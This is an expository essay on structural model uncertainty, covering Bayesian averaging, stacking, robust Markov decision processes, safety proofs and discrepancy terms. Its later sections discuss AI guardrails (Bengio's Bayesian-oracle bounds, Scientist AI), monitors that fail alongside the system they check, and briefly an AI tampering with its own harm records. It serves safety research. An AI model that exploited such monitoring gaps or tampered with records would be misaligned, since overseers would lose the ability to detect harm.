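José Bernardo and Adrian Smith distinguished three situations in their book *Bayesian Theory* (1994). In the M-closed case, the true structure is on the list of candidate models, but the analyst does not know which one it is. In the M-complete case, the analyst could write down a fuller model that represents their real beliefs but works with simpler ones because they are easier to compute or explain. In the M-open case, the analyst knows that the truth is not on the list and cannot write it down. Usage varies. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) uses "M-open" for simulations in which a known true model was left off the list, and acknowledges that this might count as M-complete under the strict definitions.

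If the true model is among the candidates, its posterior probability tends to 1 as data accumulate. With limited data, averaging protects the analyst from settling on a wrong model too soon. In the widely used tutorial *Bayesian model averaging* (1999), Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues reported that averaging gave better predictions on new data in their examples. In a published comment, Draper called the result of one example, which concerned patients with a liver disease, "hardly a rousing victory". Of the patients labelled high-risk, 81% died when Bayesian averaging assigned the label, 75% when stepwise selection of variables did and 72% when the single most probable model did. Each figure had a standard error of 5 or 6 percentage points.

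If the truth is off the list, the weights still tend to 1 for a single structure. The logarithm of the Bayes factor between M₁ and M₂ is roughly a sum of one term per observation, log f₁(xᵢ) − log f₂(xᵢ), with each model at its pseudo-true parameter value. By the law of large numbers, the average term tends to D₂ − D₁, the difference between the two models' divergences from the truth. After n observations the Bayes factor is therefore typically about

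e^(n(D₂ − D₁))

Divergence computed with natural logarithms is in nats. If M₁ is closer to the truth by 0.01 nats per observation, the Bayes factor after 1,000 observations is about e^10, or 22,000. With equal priors, M₁ receives a weight of 0.99995.

Suppose measurements follow a normal distribution, and two models have the correct spread but put the mean too high by 1 and 1.01 standard deviations. Both models are badly wrong in almost the same way, and the gap between them is only about 0.01 nats. Yet after 1,000 measurements, the analyst is nearly certain of the first model, even though its mean is off by a full standard deviation.

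The between-model variance approaches zero as the weights of all but one model do, a problem Lavine warned about with short lists of models. If the toxin data favoured the straight-line model by 22,000 to 1, the between-model standard deviation would fall from 4 cases per million to less than 0.1, but the true figure would still be 30.

### Near-certainty that depends on the sample

The exponential formula gives the typical Bayes factor, but when two models err in opposite directions the factor can vary widely between samples. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, compared two models of a fair coin, which put the chance of heads at 0.42 and 0.6. The 0.42 model is less wrong by about 0.007 nats per toss. After 1,000 tosses, the logarithm of the Bayes factor in its favour averages 7.4, with a standard deviation of about 11.5, and the worse model gets a probability above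 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. Such errors occur in more than 1% of data sets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "may become overconfident before it becomes reliable".

Yang and Zhu were interested in evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian calculation of such a tree, for five species of great apes, used 739 sites of DNA and gave the most probable tree a probability of 0.9999. Biologists have since found that different models of how sequences evolve can support conflicting trees from the same data, each with a probability near 1. Yang and Zhu suggest that comparing structures that are all about equally wrong may be a major cause of these conflicts.

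In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich, Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in macroeconomics. Economists had compared nine variants of the Smets–Wouters model, from which central banks build many of their own, and one variant had received a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the economic data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the resampled data sets one variant received more than 0.99, and five different variants did so at least once.

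They also derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for linear regressions. This variance grows when the two models approximate the truth in very different ways, when both are flexible but in largely different ways, and when they assume less noise than the data contain. The result implies that the probabilities attached to a short list of very different structures are especially likely to be overconfident, which is a problem for Draper's advice to stake out the corners of model space.

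### Stacking

Yao and colleagues proposed choosing the weights for predictive accuracy, without treating them as probabilities that a structure is true. They adapted stacking, a method that statisticians already used to combine point predictions, to combine whole probability distributions. Each model is fitted n times, with a different observation left out each time, and its prediction for the missing observation is recorded. The stacking weights are those that maximise

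(1/n) Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ, Mₖ), with wₖ ≥ 0 and Σₖ wₖ = 1

Here x₋ᵢ is the data set without observation i. Software usually approximates the n fits from a single fit. The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so the score measures how well the mixture predicts. A model that predicts poorly on most observations can therefore keep some weight if it predicts well where the others fail. A Bayesian weight, by contrast, depends on how well one structure accounts for all the data by itself.

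Yao and colleagues compared Bayesian averaging with stacking on simulated data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models were normal distributions with the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on the candidate with mean 3. Stacking kept a mixture and predicted new data better except at extremely small sample sizes. The candidate with mean 3 is 0.08 nats from the true distribution, while a 60:40 mixture of the candidates with means 3 and 4 is about 0.01 nats away. Adding more copies of the candidate with mean 4 made Bayesian averaging worse but left stacking essentially unchanged, because the copies don't make any new mixtures possible.

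In another simulation, the data came from a regression on 15 variables, and each candidate model used only one of them. Stacking predicted better than Bayesian averaging and every form of model selection tested, at nearly all sample sizes. It did worse with small samples in the simulation where the candidates used up to 15 variables. Yao and colleagues found the leave-one-out scores unreliable with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

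Yao and colleagues noted, and Yoo (2018) repeated in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, that a weighted sum of distributions cannot reproduce a truth that arises by some other operation. If 15 causes add up to produce an outcome, no mixture of 15 one-cause models is the true model. A mixture's mean must also lie between the lowest and highest means of its components, so no stacking weights on the line and the threshold could give the regulator an estimate of 30. For point predictions, analysts sometimes drop the rule that the weights sum to 1, which *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) reports may improve accuracy when the true model is not among the candidates. This could move an estimate outside the candidates' range, but the direction would still have to come from the data used to set the weights.

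Where feasible, Yao and colleagues prefer to build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. They recommend stacking because building such a model can take a lot of thought and computing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out a related tension in automated research, where an average may predict well but a scientist often needs to choose an explanation.

### Held-out data and future use

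Stacking theory guarantees that, with enough data, the leave-one-out score approaches the score the mixture would get on new observations from the same source. In the toxin experiment, each omitted animal received between 40 and 100 units, where the line and the threshold model predict almost the same risk, so the resulting weights describe performance at those doses. Leaving out the entire 40-unit group would be a stricter test because the models would have to extrapolate from 60 units down to 40, but 1/300 of a unit is still far below that range.

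A later refinement lets the weights vary with the conditions. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (2026) combines three statistical models of stars this way, so a model can get more weight for the kinds of star it predicts well. But for conditions with no observations, such weights have to come from the assumption that they change smoothly.

Stacking also needs predictions for data that the models have not used, which is a drawback when samples are small. *Bayesian Ensembling* (2025) notes that the version with a separate validation set "wastes" data. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, avoids part of this problem. He estimates each model's "optimism", the amount by which it fits its own training data better than new data, then seeks the mixture that fits best, with a penalty for favouring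 models with high optimism. He combined six machine-learning models on 12 public data sets, most of them medical, and his weights scored best on nine. The differences were small, with a mean score of 0.337 against 0.341 for stacking and 0.344 for weights of the same exponential form as the Bayesian ones (lower is better). On the largest data set, a non-linear way of combining the models did better than any set of fixed weights. Vassend also proved that his criterion converges to the ideal one if past and future observations come from the same distribution.

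The importance of the weighting method depends on the candidate models. In the simulations in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking*, accuracy was broadly similar whether or not the true model was among the candidates. This was a mild test, because even when the true model was excluded, the candidates came from the same family as it.

Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, used less carefully matched candidate models. They had a language model write 250 statistical programs for each of three tasks, predicting American counties' annual losses from wildfires, from inland floods and from hurricanes. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. In every task, Bayesian averaging put between 0.998 and 1.000 of the weight on one program, while stacking divided most of the weight between two.

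| Task | Largest Bayesian weight | Two largest stacking weights | Test score, Bayesian | Test score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

Higher scores are better, and the two methods scored almost the same. In the hurricane task, stacking gave almost no weight to the program that Bayesian averaging had given a weight of 1.000, yet it predicted about equally well. The Bayesian weight therefore greatly overstated how strongly the data from 20 counties favoured that program. In the flood task, even if −370 is the total for all ten test counties, the average is −37 per county, which is so low that the programs with weight probably predicted some losses very badly. Reweighting them did not help. Bhide and colleagues acknowledge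 that the result depends on the quality and diversity of the programs that the language model writes.

### Models that share their errors

In *A State-Space Approach to Analyze Structural Uncertainty in Physical Models*, Moosavi and Sandu list two limitations of model averaging: it needs several models, and the models may not be independent. A short derivation shows how much dependence costs. Suppose that n models each predict the same quantity, with errors eᵢ that have mean zero and variance σ². The correlation between the errors of any two models is ρ. The simple average of the predictions then has the error variance

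Var(Σ eᵢ / n) = (1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The middle bracket sums n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each covariance equal to ρσ². As n grows, the term (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero and ρ remains, so averaging removes the errors peculiar to each model but leaves the error they share.

If the errors were independent, the variance of the average would be σ²/n, so averaging n correlated models gives the same variance as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. For twenty models at ρ = 0.5, this is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

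| Correlation ρ | 5 models | 20 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

An error shared by all the models shifts their predictions together, so the spread of the predictions does not reveal it. The expected variance among the predictions is only σ²(1 − ρ). An analyst who treated the twenty models as independent would estimate the standard error of their average as √(0.5/20) × σ, or 0.16σ. The correct value is √0.525 × σ, or 0.72σ, more than four times as large. Estimating ρ requires comparing past predictions with what happened, as researchers have done for climate models.

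Models can share errors because their builders used the same data, copied the same equations or left out the same mechanism. Twenty teams that model the toxin from the same animal experiment all assume that people respond as the animals do. The formula also assumes that the errors average to zero. If every team leaves out the repair mechanism, their estimates share a bias that averaging does not reduce.

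Adding a different kind of model helps far more than adding similar ones. A hundred more models like the first twenty would raise the effective number of independent models from 1.90 to 1.98. One model of equal accuracy whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it to 2.9, if the analyst gave it about a third of the total weight. Finding such a model requires working out which assumptions the first twenty share.

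## Safety proofs when the numbers are uncertain and when the structure is

A verifier can handle uncertainty by proving that a system is safe under every model in a set, instead of averaging the models into one prediction. Existing software can often do this quickly when the models differ only in their parameter values. If they differ in structure, someone has to write down the alternative structures first.

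### Worst cases within intervals

The standard model for such proofs is the Markov decision process. It lists the states a system can be in and the actions available in each state, and it gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions.

Consider an invented plant with two cooling pumps. It is always in one of three states: both pumps work, one works, or the plant has overheated. Let Vₙ(s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of getting through n more days without overheating from state s. V₀ is 0 for the overheated state and 1 for the other two, and an overheated plant stays overheated. An algorithm called value iteration then adds one day at a time:

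Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₙ(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Engineers rarely know these probabilities exactly. An interval Markov decision process gives each one a lower and an upper bound, which analysts can often derive from data even when they cannot obtain exact values, as *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out. The usual method for such models is robust value iteration, which Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe as a game against an opponent called nature. The controller chooses an action, and nature then chooses the probabilities within the intervals that are worst for the controller:

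Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ min_P Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₙ(s′)

Finding the minimum is easy. The algorithm gives every next state its lower bound, then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the state that has the lowest value. Suppose that one pump has broken and the operators keep the plant running during the repair:

| State tomorrow | Interval | Value Vₙ | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheated | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
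| One pump works | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Both pumps work | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.61, which leaves 0.39 to assign. The worst case assigns 0.04 to overheating, which brings it to its upper bound, 0.30 to the one-pump state, and the remaining 0.05 to the state with both pumps working. The guaranteed value of running on is therefore 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.55 × 0.99, which is about 0.90. Assigning the probability in the opposite order gives the best case, about 0.97. If shutting the plant down for the repair guarantees 0.95, the robust policy is to shut it down.

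An interval model treats every transition probability as a separate unknown, except that the probabilities for each action must add up to 1. As *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, a parametric Markov model can also relate these probabilities to each other, because it writes them as formulas in shared parameters. Suppose a robot has to pass two gates, the first open with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The parametric model gives the robot a chance of at least 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 of getting through. An interval model allows both gates to have a probability of 0.1, so it guarantees only 0.01, which is valid but nine times lower than necessary.

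Shared parameters make the computation harder. For convex uncertainty sets, evaluating a policy takes polynomial time when each state's probabilities vary separately, but Suilen and colleagues list the problem as NP-hard when the probabilities are linked across states. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) reports that software can still automatically analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. The software checks whether a specification holds throughout a region of parameter values, and *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) describes how to divide the whole parameter space into regions that pass and regions that fail, with a small remainder undecided. For a related class of continuous-time models, *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) reports a conclusive answer on every benchmark,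 in most cases within a second.

### Assumptions about the states and the transition graph

All these methods need a list of states in advance. They usually also need to know which transitions are possible, an assumption called graph preservation. In the interval models that Suilen and colleagues use, a transition is either impossible, with both probability bounds at zero, or has a lower bound above zero. Every model in the set therefore has the same graph of possible transitions.

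Analysts can sometimes relax this assumption. Suilen and colleagues note that some statistical methods for interval models don't need it, so an analyst could place an interval such as 0 to 0.001 on every transition that looks impossible. This would cover an unexpected jump between listed states, but not a state that nobody listed, such as one where both pumps run but the thermometer is stuck. It would also weaken the guarantee. If the plant could have up to a 0.001 chance of overheating each day for unknown reasons, no policy could guarantee more than a 69% chance of getting through a year without overheating.

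A structure can also be wrong when its states and transitions are all correct. Suppose that each of the plant's two pumps fails in a given year with probability at most 0.02, and that the plant overheats only if both fail. A proof that treats the failures as independent bounds the probability of overheating at

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

Dalrymple and colleagues give a standard safety engineering calculation in which two redundant components that fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, both fail with probability at most 1/n².

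Now suppose that a flood in the pump room would stop both pumps, that it has a probability of 0.001 a year, and that the model leaves it out. If 0.02 is the probability of failure from all other causes, the probability of joint failure is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0014

which is three and a half times the certified bound. The result is nearly the same if the 0.02 already includes floods.

Better estimates for the individual pumps do not help. If further tests showed that each pump fails from other causes with probability at most 0.01, the certified bound would fall to 0.0001, but the true probability could still be 0.0011, which is 11 times the bound. Treating linked events as independent shrinks the set of models and can make the guarantee false, whereas treating linked parameters as separate in the gate example enlarged the set and kept the guarantee valid.

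Engineers could eventually detect the dependence from records of both pumps together, but it would take a long time. In 1,000 years of combined operation across many similar plants, they would expect 1.4 joint failures with the flood risk and 0.4 without it. Even with the flood risk, there is about a one-in-four chance of seeing none. An engineer who walked through the pump room and asked what could stop both pumps might find the problem in an afternoon.

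### Proofs that cover a set of structures

If the engineers suspect a common cause but cannot say how probable it is, they can treat the question as one of Knightian uncertainty. The verifier then has to prove the specification separately for every structure in a set, and the guarantee is the worst result. For the pumps, three possible sets give very different bounds:

| Structures in the set | Bound on joint failure |
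|---|---|
| Independent failures only | 0.0004 |
| Independent failures plus a common cause of probability up to 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| Every possible dependence between the pumps | 0.02 |

The last bound holds because the two pumps cannot fail together more often than either one fails, provided that 0.02 covers failures from every cause. It does not depend on a list of common causes, so it covers floods, power cuts and faulty batches of bearings even if nobody has thought of them. However, a single pump would have the same bound, so the proof shows no benefit from installing the second. The proof also leaves out overheating that does not involve the pumps. If a blocked pipe can stop the coolant while both pumps run, the true probability of overheating may exceed 0.02.

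Suilen and colleagues describe a version of this approach for Markov models, the multi-environment Markov decision process, which is a finite set of models with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities. The controller does not know which model is correct, but it can learn something from what happens. An optimal policy may therefore depend on the whole history, and finding one takes a lot of computation. Deciding whether some policy reaches a target with certainty in every model is PSPACE-complete when the number of models is unrestricted, so worst-case computing time probably grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

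Sets can also stand in for things that are too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving each human a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to check all of them. A self-driving car would then not need an accurate model of pedestrian psychology. But if the set includes pedestrians leaping in front of a moving car at the last moment, the verifier will reject every policy that involves driving. Excluding such leaps requires a justification. Other parts of the same model can remain probabilistic, and mathematicians are developing languages that combine the two kinds of uncertainty. The *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) from ARIA, a British government research agency, calls imprecise probabilities of this kind the most critical feature to model.

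The largest possible set contains every world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank this option highest, since a specification that holds in all possible worlds needs no world model. They also note that, without a world model, a verifier can check only relations between a system's inputs and outputs. For example, it could prove that a controller orders a shutdown whenever the thermometer reads above 90 degrees, but not that the plant then cools down.

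Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability for every possible sequence of observations, and the usual guarantees rely on realizability, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly correct. Infra-Bayesianism makes the weaker assumption that some set contains the true process, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result. For example, the hypothesis "Each pump fails with probability at most 0.02, with any dependence between them" can be true without describing floods or bearings. If the pumps fail with probability 0.05, this hypothesis is false, and the agent needs another that is true.

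### A bound on harm from competing theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a Bayesian learner could provide a similar guarantee without knowing which theory is true. The paper considers a guardrail that blocks any action an AI system proposes if the risk of harm is too high. It illustrates the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data, one of which is correct. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the others can pull the average below the correct estimate, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one. The theorems extend this to theories that are not equally plausible.

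The first theorem concerns the posterior over a finite or countable list of theories. It assumes that

- the true theory, τ*, is on the list and has a prior probability above zero,
- each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, the one τ* describes, and
- no two theories on the list give the same distribution of observations.

The posterior probability of τ* then tends to 1 as data accumulate, so after some number of observations, N, τ* always has the highest posterior probability on the list.

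The second theorem turns this into a bound on harm. Write w(τ) for the posterior probability of a theory and h(τ) for the probability of harm that it gives for the proposed action. Let τ̃ be the theory with the largest product w(τ) × h(τ), which makes it a cautious theory that is still plausible. After N observations,

w(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ w(τ*) h(τ*)

The first inequality holds because τ* has the highest posterior probability, and the second because τ̃ has the largest product. Dividing by w(τ*) gives h(τ*) ≤ h(τ̃), so the true risk is no greater than the risk under the cautious theory.

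In the toxin example from the previous sections, a dose of 1/300 of a unit causes 10 cases per million under the straight line, none under the threshold and 30 under the repair mechanism. Multiplying these by the posterior probabilities of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9 gives about 4.4, 0 and 13.3. The repair mechanism has the largest product, so the guardrail uses its figure of 30, whereas the probability-weighted average would have been about 18.

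The theorem does not give N, and nobody can tell from the data whether N has passed. Before N, the bound can fail. For example, if the true theory has a posterior probability of 0.01 and a harm probability of 0.9, their product is 0.009. A false theory with a posterior probability of 0.2 and a harm probability of 0.1 has a larger product, 0.02, so the guardrail would use the false theory and report a risk of 0.1 when the true risk is 0.9.

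The toxin data also violate the third assumption, because the line and the repair mechanism predict the same results at the tested doses. Suppose the regulator gave the line a prior of 10/12 and the other two structures 1/12 each. The line would stay ten times as probable as the repair mechanism however many high-dose animals the experimenters tested. Its product of probability and risk would also stay larger, because the repair mechanism's risk is only three times as high. The guardrail would therefore keep using 10 cases per million, even if the true figure were 30.

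### A weaker guarantee without independent data

An agent that learns from experience changes what it does, so its later observations do not come from the same distribution as its earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues proved results for this case that drop the assumptions of independent data and distinct theories, but still require the true theory to have a prior probability P(τ*) above zero.

If the true theory τ* generates the data, the reciprocal of its posterior probability, 1/w(τ*), does not rise on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of this reciprocal ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of τ* never falls below δ times its prior probability, P(τ*).

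The guardrail can use this floor to decide which theories to keep. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory stays in this set at all times. The highest harm probability in the set is then an upper bound on the true risk. In the toxin example with unequal priors, setting δ to 0.05 means α must be less than 0.05/12, or about 0.004. The repair mechanism has a posterior probability of about 0.09, so it stays in the set and the bound is 30.

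This result is weaker than the first in that it holds only with probability 1 − δ, but it applies from the first observation onwards. In practice, α is hard to choose because it requires a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true. For a million theories with equal priors, a δ of 0.05 requires α to be below 0.00000005. The set can then include many very improbable theories, and a single one that predicts disaster is enough to block an action.

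Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated ten-lever gambling machine that explodes if a reward exceeds a certain size. The agent considered 1,024 possible rules for the rewards, all equally probable at first, and the true rule was always among them. Over 10,000 games per setting, guardrails with α close to 0 blocked almost every action, while those with α close to 1 blocked few and let the machine explode often. The theorem needs α below about 0.00005 for a 95% guarantee. At intermediate values of α, the guardrails performed about as well as one that averaged the risk over the posterior. The experiment tests how cautious the bounds are when the list of theories is complete, so it provides no evidence about incomplete lists.

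### A true theory with no prior probability

All the theorems fail if the true theory is missing from the list and so has a prior probability of zero. The posterior may then never settle, as in the earlier fair-coin example, which Bengio and colleagues also use. They note that their convergence theorem can be adapted to favour the theories closest to the truth. But closeness is judged on the observed data, so the closest theory can still be badly wrong about harm.

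In the pump example, suppose that every theory on the list treats the failures as independent, and that they differ only in each pump's failure probability, which is at most 0.02. The most cautious theory gives a joint failure probability of 0.0004, so no choice of α or δ will produce a bound of 0.0014. Taking the highest estimate protects against the flood only if at least one theory on the list includes it.

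Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. They hope for bounds that need only partial theories, just as people can describe how something could go wrong without explaining everything else. Such bounds would not require a prior that includes one correct model of the whole world.

They also discuss two theories that data may not separate. One defines harm as harm that occurs, the other as harm that the system records. While the recording works, both predict the same observations, so their relative probabilities do not change. With a small enough α, the set very probably contains both until the recording first fails. If the correct theory counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can then block a first attempt at it. This is an advantage over averaging, but it depends on someone having listed both definitions.

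Later work has developed the proposal into a design called Scientist AI, a system that predicts what will happen without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail for other AI systems. A related difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that the system's estimates of what would follow from a scenario are undefined if it gives that scenario a probability of effectively zero. The paper suggests rejecting questions whose premise is too improbable. This is safer than answering them, but it only helps if somebody asks about the scenario.

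Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that consistently understates the risks of some harmful plan. They prove, under stated conditions, that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the factor by which training can increase that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that both are small, because dangerous predictors need many coordinated errors and the training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

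This extension does not solve the structural problem. The theorem measures danger relative to the Bayesian posterior, which the paper distinguishes from the true process. The paper leaves open, as a "separate" question, whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. If neither the prior nor the data indicates a risk of floods, a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will understate the risk to the pumps, yet it will not qualify as dangerous under the theorem.

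### A probability that the model is wrong

Another response is to put a number on the model's own unreliability. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple formula. Suppose that a verifier has proved that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the world model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy should then be safe in the real world with probability at least

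(1 − ε)ⁿ

Small errors accumulate quickly in this formula. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 0.90 after 100 steps and only 0.37 after 1,000. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. A guarantee of 0.99 over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001, and the same guarantee over a year of one-second steps requires an ε of about 3 in 10 billion.

The formula also depends on how the errors are related. It is valid if, given that the model has been right so far, the chance of a new error is at most ε at every step. If ε is only the overall chance of an error at each step, the errors might never coincide, so the safe lower bound is 1 − nε, which is zero for 1,000 steps at ε = 0.001. If instead the model is either right at every step or wrong at every step, the probability of safety is at least 0.999 however long the system runs. Many structural errors are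 closer to this case, since a model either includes the flood or omits it. A single probability that the structure is inadequate would describe them better than an error rate per step.

Either number needs a justification. The model's record can provide one for errors that recur in ordinary operation. If the model has made no errors in m independent steps, a 95% upper limit on ε is about 3/m, so 3,000 correct steps support a figure of 0.001 and 300,000 support 0.00001. This works only while future steps resemble past ones. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a million safe test miles may become a poor guide if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around self-driving cars. Ten years without a flood at a plant are also weak evidence about a flood with a probability of 0.001 a year. For a missing mechanism that has not yet acted, ε is someone's judgment about how thorough the modellers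 were.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to prefer a stated ε to an unstated one. They also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that no human or verifier can check.

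### Monitoring while the system runs

Since no proof can rule out an error in its own model, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking the model's predictions during operation. If observations don't match the predictions, the system should switch to a simpler backup controller rather than shut down, because turning off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. They also suggest limiting how long each certificate lasts, so that when one expires, the system moves to a safe state unless the verifier approves it again.

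Monitoring works best for errors that show up often and do little damage each time. Suppose the probability of a minor valve fault is at most 0.001 per hour in a model but 0.01 in reality. In 500 hours a monitor would typically record about five faults, but under the model the probability of four or more is less than 0.002. The operators would know that something was wrong, but not whether to change the number or look for a missing mechanism.

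*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes making monitoring part of verification. The agent would keep updating a measure of how well its model matches the environment, and would change its policy only if the change is an improvement under every model still compatible with the data. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has learned mostly from the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use that route and the robot has never seen them there. Because the robot has little data from the shortcut, the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This approach can handle a hazard that nobody has specified, provided that the hazard lies somewhere the agent can recognize as unfamiliar. The proposal is a research agenda, and Delgrange acknowledges that existing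 methods with such guarantees need extensive data and do not scale to general environments.

A monitor can also share the faults of the system it checks. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, warn that components with common data and representations can fail together, and that an evaluator's value depends on its independence. If a robot and its monitor rely on the same camera, neither will detect an obstacle hidden from that camera.

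Some structural errors don't show up in the data until the harm occurs. In the plant, each pump's record would match the model for years, and the first observation that doesn't fit could be the flood that stops both pumps. A water sensor on the pump-room floor might give enough warning to shut the plant down, but the engineers would install one only if they had already considered flooding.

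## Simulation studies of a correction term for missing structure

Modellers often suspect that their equations leave something out without knowing what it is. Instead of listing alternative structures, they can keep the one they have and add a function for the gap between it and reality. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed the standard version of this method in 2001:

observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

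The discrepancy term δ(x) is the difference, under experimental conditions x, between reality and the simulator at the best values of its parameters θ. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Computer experiments and discrepancy*, gives the original form, which also multiplies the simulator by an unknown constant. Later versions often drop the constant, as in Nuclear TALENT's teaching notes for physicists, *The KOH and BOH frameworks*.

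Since the shape of δ is unknown, Kennedy and O'Hagan gave it a Gaussian process prior. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, define a Gaussian process as a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The mean is usually zero, and a common choice for the covariance between δ(x) and δ(x′) is

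s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The constant s sets the typical size of the discrepancy, and ℓ sets how quickly it changes with x. Two values of δ have a correlation of 0.61 if their inputs are ℓ apart, but only 0.01 if they are 3ℓ apart, so an observation carries information about the discrepancy only at nearby inputs.

With the correction term, one smooth discrepancy can explain a long run of errors in one direction, such as readings that all fall below the simulator's curve, so θ need not change. Ordinary calibration usually assumes independent errors, which makes such a run very improbable, so the fit shifts θ to break it up.

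### A machine with friction

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) tested the method on a simulated machine that converts effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line, work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency. In the true process friction takes a growing share of the work:

work = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

At an effort of 4, the machine does 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.6 it would do without friction. β still has a well-defined true value of 0.65, the slope of the true curve at zero effort.

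*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) reports the results of fitting the line without a discrepancy term. The table gives the estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Observations | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
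| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 observations between 2 and 6, the true value is 17 standard deviations from the estimate. The estimates in each column converge on a different pseudo-true value, because the best-fitting straight line depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

That dependence can reveal a structural error. With 91 observations in each range, the estimates from the lowest and highest ranges differ by almost four times the standard error of the difference, but with 11 the estimates are nearly the same. Lei and colleagues suggest that comparing fits to different experiments in this way could help measure discrepancy.

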